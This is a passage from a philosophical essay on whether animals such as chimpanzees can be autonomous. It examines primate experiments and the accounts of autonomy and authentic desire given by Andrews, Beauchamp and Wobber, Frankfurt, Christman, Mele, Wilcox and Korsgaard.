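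Philosophers distinguish these two ways of responding to evidence. Melis and Monsó, in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that many animals can respond to reasons for belief without reflecting on them. *Nonverbal Rationality?* gives the example of someone who believes there are apples in the cupboard, looks again and finds none. She can drop the belief automatically. The stone is harder to deal with because it is not direct evidence of where the apple is. It matters only because of what the chimpanzee took the rattle to mean. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what supports their expectations. It is less clear whether they also think about those expectations as their own.

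Some other experiments fit Engelmann's view better. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let apes and children choose between a large and a small reward in two boxes with windows. They then turned the boxes so that lenses in the other windows changed how big the rewards looked. When the second view conflicted with the first, apes and five-year-olds peeked in from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. The apes behaved as if they knew they had a reason to check. Yet *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that when a partner pointed to the other box, the children checked again and the chimpanzees ignored the partner. In the 2026 abstract, chimpanzees did respond to a competitor's choice if the competitor had seen evidence that they had not seen, although the statistical support for this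 is much weaker than for the other results.

Engelmann also found a limit in an earlier study of 16 chimpanzees. In one task, a researcher put one reward under a single cup and another under one of two other cups, so only the single cup was certain to hold a reward. The chimpanzees did no better than chance. An animal that could reliably compare how certain it was of each cup should have found this easy.

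All of these experiments concern beliefs about where food is. A chimpanzee that gives up the first box has corrected one such belief, but it still wants the apple, and the experiment gives it no reason to ask whether it should want it.

### From recognising intentions to acting on one's own

Andrews divides Christman's definition of autonomy into two parts: being directed by internal considerations and being one's own person. She proposes that the ability to distinguish intentional from unintentional actions is sufficient for the first part. She reasons that someone who can do this recognises, at least implicitly, that an agent is responsible for some actions and not for others.

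The experiments, however, show that chimpanzees can sort *other* individuals' actions, whereas internal direction is about how a chimpanzee produces its own. An animal with two fixed action patterns, one that makes it walk away from a teasing hand and one that makes it wait at a fumbling hand, would pass the unwilling-or-unable test even though stimuli determined everything it did. Andrews says such an animal cannot be autonomous.

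She could answer that such an animal only reacts to the way hands move and does not recognise intentions. But even if it did recognise them, its response could still be automatic. A person who recognises an insult may blush before they can do anything about it, even though their understanding of what the other person meant is sophisticated.

Acting for a goal also doesn't show that an animal recognises goals in others. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever because of what they expected from it, but the experiments supporting this did not test whether they recognised goals in other rats.

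Perhaps one can recognise intentions in others only by drawing on one's own experience of having them. If so, a chimpanzee that recognises intentions must have intentions of its own. But Csibra argues that infants can attribute goals to actions without understanding desires, and the same could be true of Uller's chimpanzees.

Andrews may instead mean an animal's ability to tell its *own* intentional acts from its unintentional ones. That would support her inference, since an animal can hardly make this distinction unless some of its acts are intentional. A researcher could test for this ability by comparing what a chimpanzee does after accidentally dropping a nut with what it does after throwing one away. But the studies Andrews cites did not test for it.

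Experiments on what chimpanzees themselves are trying to do give more direct evidence of how they produce their own actions than experiments on whether they recognise intentions. Beauchamp and Wobber describe one by Alicia Melis and colleagues in which a person put food in two clear boxes and turned her back. One box's door opened silently, and the other's made a loud scratching noise. The chimpanzees, who had already tried both doors, went for the quiet box without any training in stealing, apparently because noise would make the person turn round and take the food away. An animal that simply disliked the noise would make the same choice, but if the chimpanzees were avoiding the person's attention, they should stop caring about the noise when nobody is there to hear it.

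### Practice, learning and self-control

For the second part of the definition, Andrews suggests that an authentic self is one that an agent has created rather than received fully formed. This requires the ability to change oneself deliberately. A person might do this by thinking through her reasons, but she might also build habits or learn to control her emotions, and apes could perhaps do the same.

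Andrews says that researchers have not studied this question directly. She points out that great apes learn by watching. Orangutans, for example, will move to within a few inches of what another individual is doing and then try it themselves. Some researchers also think that apes practise to get better at things, but her source for this is a personal communication from the primatologist Anne Russon. Personality studies have found six basic traits in chimpanzees and five in orangutans. These traits describe how individuals differ, but Andrews can only suggest studying how and why their personalities change.

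Later work adds more evidence of learning. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, analysed about 15 hours of film of wild chimpanzees using tools in Senegal. A tool passed from one chimpanzee to another 33 times, mostly between mothers and their young. Afterwards, the giver spent less time using tools, while the receiver spent more time using them and got more mouthfuls of food. Hernandez-Aguilar regards these transfers as a form of teaching. Yarbrough (2026), in *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others*, reports on a nine-year study in Uganda, which found that adolescents, especially females, pay close attention to how others groom.

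Andrews's kind of self-change requires learning, but learning alone isn't enough. A young chimpanzee that pokes a borrowed stick into a termite mound is probably trying to get termites, and its skill improves as a by-product. To test whether apes want to improve, a researcher could teach only some of them that they will need a difficult tool the next day, then let all of them handle it while it brings no reward. If the apes that had been taught this practised more than the others, their practice would depend on the skill they expected from it, just as a goal-directed rat's pressing depends on the food.

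*Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026), a Primatology.net article, reports new evidence about self-control. Chimpanzees at Ngamba Island could pull a rope to drag a tray of pineapple away from whoever was eating from it. When nobody was there to lose the fruit, every chimpanzee pulled every time. They held back more often when the victim would have been a friend than a stranger. Nascimento (2026), in *Chimpanzés roubam menos de amigos, diz estudo*, presents this as controlling an impulse for the sake of a good relationship. The gap of nine percentage points is modest, and a chimpanzee might also hold back because it expects trouble. In both cases it refrains from something it would otherwise do, which is one of the abilities on Andrews's list. However, holding back on one occasion does not show that a chimpanzee is trying to become an individual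 who steals less.

Even clear evidence of self-change might not establish authenticity. A recruit whom a sect has indoctrinated could get up at five every morning to train himself to be more obedient. He would be changing himself deliberately and with great effort, but for an aim that other people gave him. And if a woman has been patient since childhood without having to work at it, her patience is surely her own. An agent's first deliberate change to itself must also come from a desire that it did not create. If that makes the desire inauthentic, it is hard to see how acting on it could produce an authentic self.

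### Beauchamp and Wobber's account

Beauchamp and Wobber avoid these problems by asking whether chimpanzees can *act* autonomously, not whether they are autonomous persons. Autonomous action, in their account, requires liberty (the absence of controlling influences) and agency (self-initiated intentional action). An intentional action must follow some plan, so dropping food by accident does not count. The agent must also understand the action and its likely consequences well enough, though not as an expert would. If a female chimpanzee mates with a male because he has repeatedly attacked her, she acts intentionally, but his coercion deprives her of autonomy.

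| | Andrews | Beauchamp and Wobber |
|---|---|---|
| What is autonomous | An individual | An action |
| Evidence of internal direction | Telling intentional from unintentional actions | Acting on a plan with enough understanding |
| What makes a motive one's own | The agent can deliberately change itself | No separate requirement, if nothing controls the agent |
| What takes autonomy away | Control by external forces | Coercion, some manipulation, and internal states such as uncontrollable rage |

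Beauchamp and Wobber's account demands more than Andrews's in one respect, because it concerns how the agent produces its own action. This is an improvement, and the evidence for it is stronger. The account demands less in another respect, because an ape does not have to create itself or approve of its desires. Beauchamp and Wobber reject theories on which an autonomous agent must endorse its desires on reflection, arguing that a strong desire could cause its own endorsement and that people often choose a snack without ever having reflected on their taste for snacks.

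Their own account has a similar gap. An uncontrollable desire takes away autonomy and an ordinary strong desire does not, so they need a way to tell when a desire controls the agent and when it is simply what the agent wants, but they leave problems of internal self-control aside. They also say that understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and that an autonomous action must have a substantial amount of both. Although they know of nobody who has worked out how much is enough, they see no reason to doubt that chimpanzees qualify.

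Without a threshold, it is hard to say which other animals count as autonomous. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food that made it ill knows what the lever does, no longer wants the food, and is under no threat. Unless planning requires more than that, the rat acts autonomously. Beauchamp and Wobber could accept this, since they treat autonomy as a psychological notion and do not suggest that chimpanzees can adopt moral rules. But autonomy in their sense would then be only a small part of what an animal needs to be a moral agent.

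Their liberty condition also complicates how we interpret the experiments, because they count captivity as a coercive influence and say that rewards can be manipulative. Most of the chimpanzees described above lived in captivity and worked for food. An experiment can still show that an animal has the abilities needed for autonomous action, just as a prisoner can show that she knows how to plan, even if the animal has little chance to use them.

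### Group hunting in the Taï forest

Wild chimpanzees choose for themselves when to hunt. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, according to Andrews's summary of work by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, they hunt only in groups, whereas chimpanzees elsewhere may hunt alone or not at all. Boesch describes four roles:

- The driver starts the hunt by forcing the prey to move through the trees in one direction.
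- The blocker climbs trees to keep the prey on course.
- The chaser climbs up under the prey to catch it.
- The ambusher moves quietly in front of the prey and cuts off its escape.

The hunters can change roles as the prey and the other hunters move, and they share the meat afterwards. Drivers and ambushers rarely make the catch, and they usually get about a third as much meat as the chimpanzee that does. But an ambusher who correctly anticipates the prey and the other hunters gets as much as the captor. Andrews thinks this looks like a group norm, in which each chimpanzee takes the role it ought to take and the group expects its members to share the meat accordingly.

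On a rival reading, each chimpanzee is hunting for itself. One chases a monkey, a second sees where the monkey is likely to flee and goes there, and a third takes the best position still free. An observer on the ground would see a driver, a blocker and an ambusher, although none of the chimpanzees has a plan for the group. This reading fits the view in *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) that human culture depends on sharing intentions with others as well as understanding what they intend. Boesch objected in a commentary that researchers should take observations of wild chimpanzees' joint hunting more seriously.

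The changes of role do not help decide between the readings, because the place where the team needs a hunter is often also where he is most likely to catch something himself. Andrews's phrase "ought to take on" is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to a group norm or only to what serves the hunter's own goal. A chess player ought to move her rook if she wants to win, but she breaks no group norm by leaving it where it is.

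The choice between these readings hardly affects the question of autonomy. In both, the ambusher acts on its own expectation of where the monkey will go, and a chimpanzee hunting only for itself could satisfy Beauchamp and Wobber's conditions as well as one hunting for the group. The dispute matters more for Andrews's claim that apes can have a sense of norms without a theory of mind.

Meat sharing is better evidence for norms than hunting roles are, because each chimpanzee's search for the best position explains the roles but not why the captor lets others have some of the meat. Still, an ambusher who guessed right is probably close by when the monkey dies, and may get a large share because it is among the first to reach the carcass. Researchers could test this by comparing its share with that of a chimpanzee who was equally close but took no part in the hunt. It would be even stronger evidence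 for norms if other chimpanzees, with no meat at stake, objected when a captor gave a successful ambusher nothing.

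## What makes a motive one's own: Christman's account

The chimpanzee ambusher in the Taï forest wants meat and pursues it cleverly. A human case shows why this cleverness doesn't settle whether the want is the chimpanzee's own in the sense that autonomy requires.

Suppose a surgeon who owns forty paintings by an unknown artist secretly operates on a sleeping man and gives him a craving for that artist's work. When the man wakes up, he starts buying the paintings. He compares prices, sells his car to raise money, and finds a private seller when someone outbids him at an auction. If he got sick of the paintings he would stop, so he would pass an outcome devaluation test. The cause of his behaviour is inside his head, and he is as flexible as any other collector, but the surgeon seems to control what he wants.

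There are two well-known views of what the collector lacks. Harry Frankfurt's depends on what a person now thinks of his own desire, while Christman's depends on what he would think of it if he knew how he came to have it.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug in order to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt is mainly interested in a stronger attitude, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. He calls this a second-order volition.

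He illustrates this with three addicts, whose cravings are all impossible to resist:

- The unwilling addict hates his craving, fights it and always loses. He also wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to win. By taking its side he makes it more truly his own, so he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will.
- The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone whom this craving moves.
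- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Although he couldn't stop wanting the drug, Frankfurt thinks that he takes it of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt counts all very young children, and all non-human animals that have desires, as wantons. A wanton can still reason very well about how to get what it wants. Rats that stop pressing a lever for food that made them ill could be wantons, and so could chimpanzees that give up a box when its rattle turns out to come from a stone. The experiments on goal-directed action are therefore not evidence against Frankfurt's claim about animals.

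On Frankfurt's model, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. He was writing about free will and what it is to be a person, but his model became the most influential account of authenticity in the literature on autonomy.

### The regress

A surgeon could also give the collector a second-order volition, so that he is glad to have the craving and wants it to move him. He would then resemble the willing addict. If the craving still does not seem to be his own, then the second-order volition must have to be his own too. But if a third-order desire has to endorse that volition, something must make the third-order desire his own, and the series has no obvious end.

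Frankfurt saw the problem and answered that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with one of his first-order desires, because this commitment leaves no question to ask at any higher level. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary, as Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt later compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who keeps getting the same answer, and has no reason to expect a different one, could keep checking for ever, but it is not arbitrary to stop. In 1992 he relied instead on satisfaction, the absence of any tendency to change one's condition.

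The comparison with arithmetic answers Watson's complaint well, because it shows that a person can have a reason to stop asking. But it doesn't resolve the collector's case, because a surgeon who can implant a craving can presumably also make his patient satisfied with it.

Frankfurt accepted this result. He considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted to a drug, and says that both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes it. He compares them to two people who each flick a different switch for the same light at the same moment. Anyone who still thinks the collector isn't governing himself needs a theory that takes account of how his desire arose.

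### Christman's three conditions of 1991

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) tries to explain what makes a motive a person's own. He grants that everyone's values come from influences over the course of their life, so the task is to say which influences undermine self-government. He doesn't think we can identify them by checking how well a person's desires fit together, because brainwashers could condition someone to have entirely consistent desires and keep her that way for her whole life.

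Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or she would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, depend on factors that inhibit self-reflection.
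3. The self-reflection in the first condition is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences be transitive. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, for example, she must also prefer tea to milk.

The collector was asleep during the operation, so the second half of the first condition applies to him. If he had been aware of what the surgeon was doing, he would presumably have tried to stop it, so he is not autonomous with respect to the craving. By contrast, a woman who has come to like olives by eating them with friends probably never noticed the change, but she wouldn't have minded if she had, so her taste for olives meets the condition.

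Christman's conditions don't restrict what a person may want, or even how she may come to want it. He says that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to acquire her desires that way. For example, someone who pays a hypnotist to make her enjoy running could be autonomous in enjoying it. The collector, by contrast, could object that no one asked for his consent.

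Christman uses the second condition to stop the regress. It requires the person's reflection to be free of certain kinds of interference, instead of requiring her to endorse that reflection from a higher level.

### Alice and the heroin

Mele objected that a good history isn't enough to make a motive one's own. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) retells Mele's main example. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict in order to experience addiction directly. She succeeds. Later she realises the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but by then she can't.

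Alice gave herself the desire, and her reflection at the time was rational and undistorted, so she appears to meet all three conditions. But she is now stuck with a desire she has good reason to want to lose, and Mele thinks she is clearly not self-governing in still having it.

He concludes that developing a desire autonomously is different from continuing to have it autonomously, and that both are different from being autonomous in how the desire affects what one does. He proposes that a person autonomously has a desire over some period only if, during that time, she either could shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best. A father who could not stop loving his daughter if he tried may meet this condition because he has no wish to stop, but Alice does not meet it.

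According to a note in Mele's paper, Christman wrote to him that he wanted his rationality requirement to apply in the present as well as when the desire developed. That requirement would probably exclude Alice, since her craving openly conflicts with her own judgement, though it depends on how much conflict a minimally rational person can have. In a later essay, Christman agrees more directly that an addict who sees his problem clearly but can't resist his cravings is not autonomous, and says that an autonomous person must be able to change the traits she feels alienated from.

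Christman's reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extends the account from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He also admits that two problems remain. One is that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done. The woman who likes olives might have resisted them if she had paid attention on a day when she had a stomach ache, but this surely has no bearing on whether the taste is hers.

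The other problem is that people can value a trait but dislike how they got it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the "crotchety old teacher" who taught him. A woman who would have run away from her childhood lessons if she could have would fail the first condition, even though she now plays every evening and seems fully autonomous about her music.

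### The five conditions of 2009

Christman revised the theory again in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). The new version concerns a person's basic values and commitments and has five conditions, which Quante (2012) quotes in full in *Autonomous by default*. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a commitment if the following conditions hold.

Competency:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on the commitment. This takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities.
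2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on this commitment and on her other basic motives.

Authenticity:

3. Suppose that she reflected on the commitment critically and at length, in a variety of circumstances, in the light of how she came to have it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it. In other words, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
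5. Nothing would distort this imagined reflection.

The last three conditions together make a single claim, that if she reflected properly, she would not be alienated. She doesn't have to actually reflect, but condition 2 requires that she be able to.

Christman's earlier essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, explains what he means by alienation. Being alienated from a trait is much stronger than lacking enthusiasm for it. The person feels negatively about the trait and experiences it as an external constraint. She wants to reject it, change it as far as she can, and resist its effects.

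Christman uses the concept of alienation because he thinks Frankfurt's idea of identifying with a desire is ambiguous. If identifying with a desire only means admitting that one has it, the condition is too weak, since an addict can admit to a craving that controls his life. If it means approving of the desire, the condition is too strong, because people can be responsible for traits they don't fully approve of, such as a little vanity or a short temper. A man who is wryly resigned to his vanity is not alienated from it, so it can still be his own.

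### The revolutionary

In the same essay, Christman imagines a woman devoted to a revolutionary movement. She is still devoted to it only because someone kidnapped and tortured her years ago, but she doesn't know this because she has suppressed the memory. Christman uses the case to explain why history matters, and it can also show how the five conditions work together. The details below are additions to his example.

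1. She organises meetings, recruits members and carries out what she plans, so she can act on her commitment.
2. She left the church in her twenties after years of thinking about her faith, so she can reflect on what matters most to her.
3. Now imagine that she remembers the kidnapping. She thinks about it for months, on good days and bad ones, alone and with friends inside and outside the movement.
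4. Perhaps she would come to feel that her captors put this devotion into her, and would want to be rid of it. If so, she is not autonomous in her devotion. This is already true today, while she remembers nothing and feels perfectly committed. But she might instead be horrified by the kidnapping and still find the cause just. In that case the devotion is her own.
5. Neither answer counts if she would reach it only under the influence of drugs or threats, or because her schooling had left her unable to question what she was told.

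The fourth condition deals with the piano teacher's case. It depends on what she would think of the *commitment*, given how it arose, not on whether she approves of how it arose. She can think that what her captors did was unforgivable and still keep her values.

### Reflection that never takes place

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. Somebody who never asked how to live would count as fully autonomous as long as she would not reject her way of life if she did ask. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection. The reviewer also worries, on political grounds, that if autonomy depends on how a person would respond, other people could work out on her behalf that she is autonomous. That fits badly with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves.

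Christman does not think an unused capacity to reflect is enough for autonomy. If a woman could reflect but never does, and would reject some of her traits if she did, he says she isn't autonomous when she acts from them. The disagreement is over people who never reflect and would have nothing to reject. A man might always have helped his neighbours without wondering why, and be content with his reasons if he examined them. It is hard to see how examining them would turn his kindness from something imposed on him into something of his own. It might make him wiser, but Christman's theory concerns a basic status that most adults are supposed to have, and he seems right not to require actual reflection for it.

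Actual reflection can also cause problems, some of which Christman describes himself. Someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage may badly damage it, even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Reflection can be mistaken, too. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is married to someone else. When he reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that they are only a friend's concern. His love seems more truly his own than his belief that it is only friendship.

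But Jude's case is also a problem for hypothetical reflection. If he reflected for longer, still influenced by his strict religious upbringing, he might disown his love for Sue. To avoid concluding that the love isn't his own, Christman would have to count the upbringing as a distorting factor. Yet many people sincerely hold values they got from a strict upbringing, so the theory needs a criterion for when such an upbringing distorts reflection and when it merely gives the person a point of view from which to reflect.

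Quante has a different reason for thinking the theory too weak. Christman seems to treat only deep alienation as incompatible with autonomy, and he describes it as leaving a person unable to present even "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others. Most inner conflict is milder. Someone who dislikes her own ambition, and half wants to be free of it, can still tell people who she is. If such mild alienation takes away autonomy, the theory becomes nearly as demanding as Frankfurt's, but if it never does, people lose autonomy only when their sense of who they are breaks down. Quante complains that Christman gives no criterion for the cases in between.

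### A mind that would approve

A more serious objection is that a well-manipulated person would approve of the manipulation. Weimer illustrates this with psychological twins, two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed her mind in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted the other's against her will. Many people want to say that only the first has her values autonomously, but Weimer argues that it will be hard to distinguish the twins with a hypothetical test, because a person's present mind determines how she would respond to it.

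This doesn't follow, because Christman asks each twin to reflect on her *own* history. Suppose both love the sea and hate being controlled. The first would be pleased to learn that her grandfather taught her to sail, while the second might be appalled to learn about the neurologist. Their minds are the same, but they would be reacting to different histories, so one twin could pass the test and the other fail.

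Christman's account can't distinguish between the twins if they don't care where their values came from. Neither would object on learning the origin of their values, so both would count as autonomous. A neurologist could therefore satisfy the account by implanting this indifference along with the values.

Christman raised this danger in 1991 as an objection to Robert Young's theory, which holds that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning its source. He pointed out that the theory would fail if the conditioning had been strong enough to secure her approval in advance. His own account guards against this by requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection. He counts a factor as distorting if it guarantees a particular result, and his examples are torture, certain drugs, and an education that leaves hardly any room for questions.

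Implanted indifference does seem to guarantee the result of a twin's reflection. But the ordinary twin has the same indifference, and it guarantees the same result in her. If it distorts her reflection too, she isn't autonomous either, although she is just an easy-going person who grew up normally. If it distorts only the other twin's reflection, it must do so because of where it came from. But then the implantation itself takes away that twin's autonomy, and asking what she would say about it adds nothing.

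Mele's later theory takes this more direct approach. According to Weimer, Mele holds that a value is not authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. That fits the art collector well, because the surgeon bypassed his working ability to assess his tastes. If he is practically unable to shed the craving as a result, then on this view it is not authentically his, however pleased he is with it.

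### The sentence that Andrews quotes

The definition behind Andrews's second step comes from Christman's entry on autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Christman introduces it with the words "Put most simply", and it is not any of these theories. Andrews quotes the older version of the entry, in which to be autonomous is "to be one's own person". The current version replaces this phrase with "to govern oneself" but keeps the part about motives that are not simply imposed from outside.

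The sentence is a general description of autonomy, and the entry goes on to describe rival theories that spell it out in different ways. Christman's own theory requires a capacity for critical reflection, which is not part of that description. The entry also says that young children lack autonomy, whereas Andrews treats the exclusion of young children as a reason to reject Korsgaard's demand for reflection. Andrews can still develop the general description in another direction, but an ape that fits her reading of it could fail Christman's conditions.

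### A mother, a dog and a two-year-old

The difference is clear when we apply Christman's 2009 conditions to motives that evolution or training produced. Strictly, the conditions concern a person's basic values and commitments, so applying them to a dog's liking for walks extends them slightly.

| Motive | Main source | Can the agent act on it? | Can the agent reflect on it? | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
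| A woman's urge to comfort her crying baby | Evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reflection would not alienate her from it |
| A chimpanzee's urge to comfort her infant | Evolution | Yes | Disputed, with little direct evidence | Only if she can reflect on it |
| A dog's wish to walk calmly beside its owner | Training | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| A two-year-old's wish to share her toys | Evolution and upbringing | Often | Not yet | No |

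A mother who gets up when her baby cries at night did not choose the urge to do so. Natural selection presumably favoured mothers who felt it. If she learns this and decides that she is glad to have the urge, or at least has no objection to it, then it is her own on Christman's conditions. A chimpanzee mother may have inherited a very similar urge from the same distant ancestors. If hers is not autonomous, the reason must be something other than its origin.

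An outside origin does not by itself prevent a motive from being one's own, because human motives have outside origins too. People inherit hunger, fear and much of their affection for their children. They learn their language, their manners and most of their first moral ideas from adults they did not choose. If any of this made a motive foreign, nobody would have motives of their own. So the fact that evolution gave an animal its desires, or that a trainer shaped them, is not enough to show that the animal lacks autonomy.

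The conditions are less useful for comparing one animal with another. Imagine two dogs that walk calmly at heel, one because its owner gave it biscuits and the other because its owner gave it electric shocks. Neither can reflect critically on its motives, so both fail the second condition, and the theory doesn't distinguish between them any further. Yet many people would feel that the second owner had interfered with the dog in a way that the first had not.

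The two-year-old fails the same condition, but she will probably meet it one day. One could therefore ask whether she will be alienated from her habit of sharing when she is thirty and can look back on how her parents taught it to her. This would test whether the adult is autonomous with respect to the habit, if she still has it, but not whether the child is governing herself now. The adult would also judge her upbringing partly by standards she got from it.

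Mele's condition also has trouble with toddlers, because very young children have few capacities for control that anyone could bypass. *On Manipulated Agents and History Sensitive Compatibilism* argues for combining his historical requirement for developed agents with a non-historical theory for agents who are just starting out, such as toddlers. Some arrangement like this seems unavoidable, because a child can't have judged her first values by values she already had.

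### What a dog would think if it could reflect

One might drop the second condition and keep the rest. The dog with the biscuits can't reflect on its training, but perhaps it would not be alienated from its good behaviour if it did. Since Christman accepts hypothetical reflection, it may seem arbitrary to count it for an adult who never reflects but not for a dog.

It is hard to say what would make the claim about the dog true. Suppose first that it is strictly impossible for a dog to reflect on its motives. On the standard account of "if … would" statements, which comes mainly from David Lewis, such a statement is automatically true when its "if" part is impossible. It would then be true both that the dog would be alienated if it reflected and that it would not be. The same would hold for the dog with the shocks, so the test could not distinguish between the two dogs.

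Suppose instead that a dog could reflect, though it would then be very unlike any real dog. It would need some idea of its own desires, its past and how else it might have turned out. It would also need standards for judging whether its life was acceptable, and we would have to choose them. A dog with a deep loyalty to its owner would approve of its training, while one with a human resentment of being controlled might be disgusted by it. Nothing about the actual dog determines which of these imaginary dogs we should consult.

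The man who helps his neighbours without thinking about it, by contrast, already has views about kindness, duty and what makes a life worth living. These views largely settle what he would say if he reflected, so it makes sense to credit him with an answer he has never given. The capacity to reflect is therefore more than an additional requirement in Christman's theory, because without it the question in the fourth condition has no definite answer.

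Conflicting desires are not enough for alienation, even a simpler kind that does not involve reflection. Christman's description of alienation includes conflicted motivation and a feeling of constraint, and an animal might have something like both. A hungry dog that has learned to fear the corner where its bowl stands may go forward, back away and whine. But this shows only two opposing desires, which Frankfurt's wanton addict can also have. To be alienated, the dog would have to oppose its fear, not just be hungry and afraid at once.

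### Wilcox on altered desires

*The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals* (Wilcox, 2022) offers a way to distinguish the two dogs without asking what they would think. Wilcox accepts that animals can't reflect on or endorse their desires, and so lack autonomy in the sense that matters for people. But an animal's desires can still be more or less its own, depending on the part it played in forming them.

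An animal usually forms a desire in stages. It goes somewhere or tries something and feels certain sensations. From these it forms beliefs, or something that works like beliefs, about what is pleasant and unpleasant, and comes to want some things and avoid others. It doesn't choose its desires, but it has some control over the experiences that lead to them. For example, if it bites into a sour fruit, it can spit it out and look elsewhere.

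Wilcox describes two kinds of interference with this process. In the first, which is direct, someone drugs a dog or operates on its brain so that it wants a walk only once a week. The new desire isn't based on anything the dog has felt or learned. In the second, an experimenter gives a mother monkey a painful shock whenever she comes near her child, until she no longer wants to touch it. The monkey forms this aversion from her own sensations and beliefs, but the experimenter has forced the sensations on her and she can't escape them. Wilcox argues that in both cases the animal has less control over how the desire forms and less ownership of the result, and that this undermines its agency.

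Training with biscuits is different, because the dog can refuse the biscuit. Wilcox therefore sees nothing wrong with teaching a dog to walk calmly this way.

Wilcox thinks that altering an animal's desires can harm it even if it never notices and feels no worse afterwards. Some philosophers explain the harm by saying that the new desires are unnatural for the species. Wilcox replies that individual animals often want unusual things, like the polar bear that regularly plays with a sled dog instead of hunting it. The appeal to natural desires also covers only *what* the animal ends up wanting, when the problem seems to lie in how somebody made it want that.

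The argument relies heavily on the intuition that the dog with the altered brain was harmed apart from any effect on its health or happiness, and not everyone will share that intuition. But the distinction between the cases is useful even to those who don't. It does for animals roughly what Mele's idea of bypassing does for people, and it requires only the modest kind of control an animal has when it can stay or leave.

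The account has trouble with inherited motives. The chimpanzee mother took no part in forming her basic urge to comfort her infant. If ownership depends on taking part, she seems to own this urge less than a taste for a fruit she tried last week, which is odd. Wilcox could say that inherited urges belong to the normal process and that only interference by another agent removes ownership. But if a brain tumour changed the dog's desires in exactly the way the surgeon did, it would be hard to explain why they were any more the dog's own. Wilcox admits that the account doesn't yet explain what is bad about addiction or psychosis in animals, and that its boundaries are vague. A starving dog, for instance, is not very free to refuse a biscuit.

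Christman's account suggests what evidence could bear on whether an animal's goal is its own. A researcher would have to know how the animal came to have the desire, and in particular whether it could have withdrawn from the experiences that produced it. There are often records of this for animals that people have raised and trained.

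## Whether an autonomous agent must be able to examine its reasons

On Christman's account, an agent that cannot reflect critically on its motives is not autonomous. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, also requires a kind of reflection, but her reason has more to do with morality. She thinks acting morally means doing something because one judges that one ought to, and that only an agent that can question its motives can do this.

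Korsgaard made the argument in 2006 in a reply to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who sees the building blocks of morality in apes' empathy and cooperation. She does not deny that apes help one another. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) says that people who look for the roots of morality in altruism overlook the form of moral motivation. A chimpanzee that shares food because it feels for a hungry companion does the same thing as a woman who shares hers because she thinks she ought to, but only the woman has a moral motive in Korsgaard's sense.

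### What Korsgaard grants to animals

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, distinguishes an action from a reaction using the example of a person who smells a pie. The smell can make her mouth water, which is a reaction, and can also send her to the kitchen. Going to the kitchen is an action because she takes it to be an appropriate response to the smell, while salivating doesn't depend on whether it seems appropriate to her.

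On Korsgaard's view, animals act too, because their instincts connect what they perceive with a response that seems called for. A cat sees a scurrying mouse as something to chase. Korsgaard uses "instinct" broadly enough to include learned responses, so a puppy that has met a porcupine and now sees porcupines as things to avoid is also acting on instinct. She calls the ability to learn such connections intelligence, and distinguishes it from reason.

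Korsgaard's 2009 book *Self-Constitution* gives animals a primitive kind of autonomy. As Kohler explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, she regards an animal's instincts as its own principles, so the animal is the author of what it does when it acts on them. A frightened animal can choose where to hide, but it can't decide that danger is no reason to hide. Andrews, by contrast, describes an animal that runs wholly on fixed action patterns as under external control.

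Korsgaard also grants animals several forms of self-consciousness. In *Interacting with Animals* (2011), she points out that a tiger who stands downwind of her prey is keeping track of her own position, and that an animal that makes a submissive gesture is keeping track of its rank. Koko the gorilla and Alex the parrot, who both learned some human language, seemed able to express the idea "I want", so they may have been aware of their own desires.

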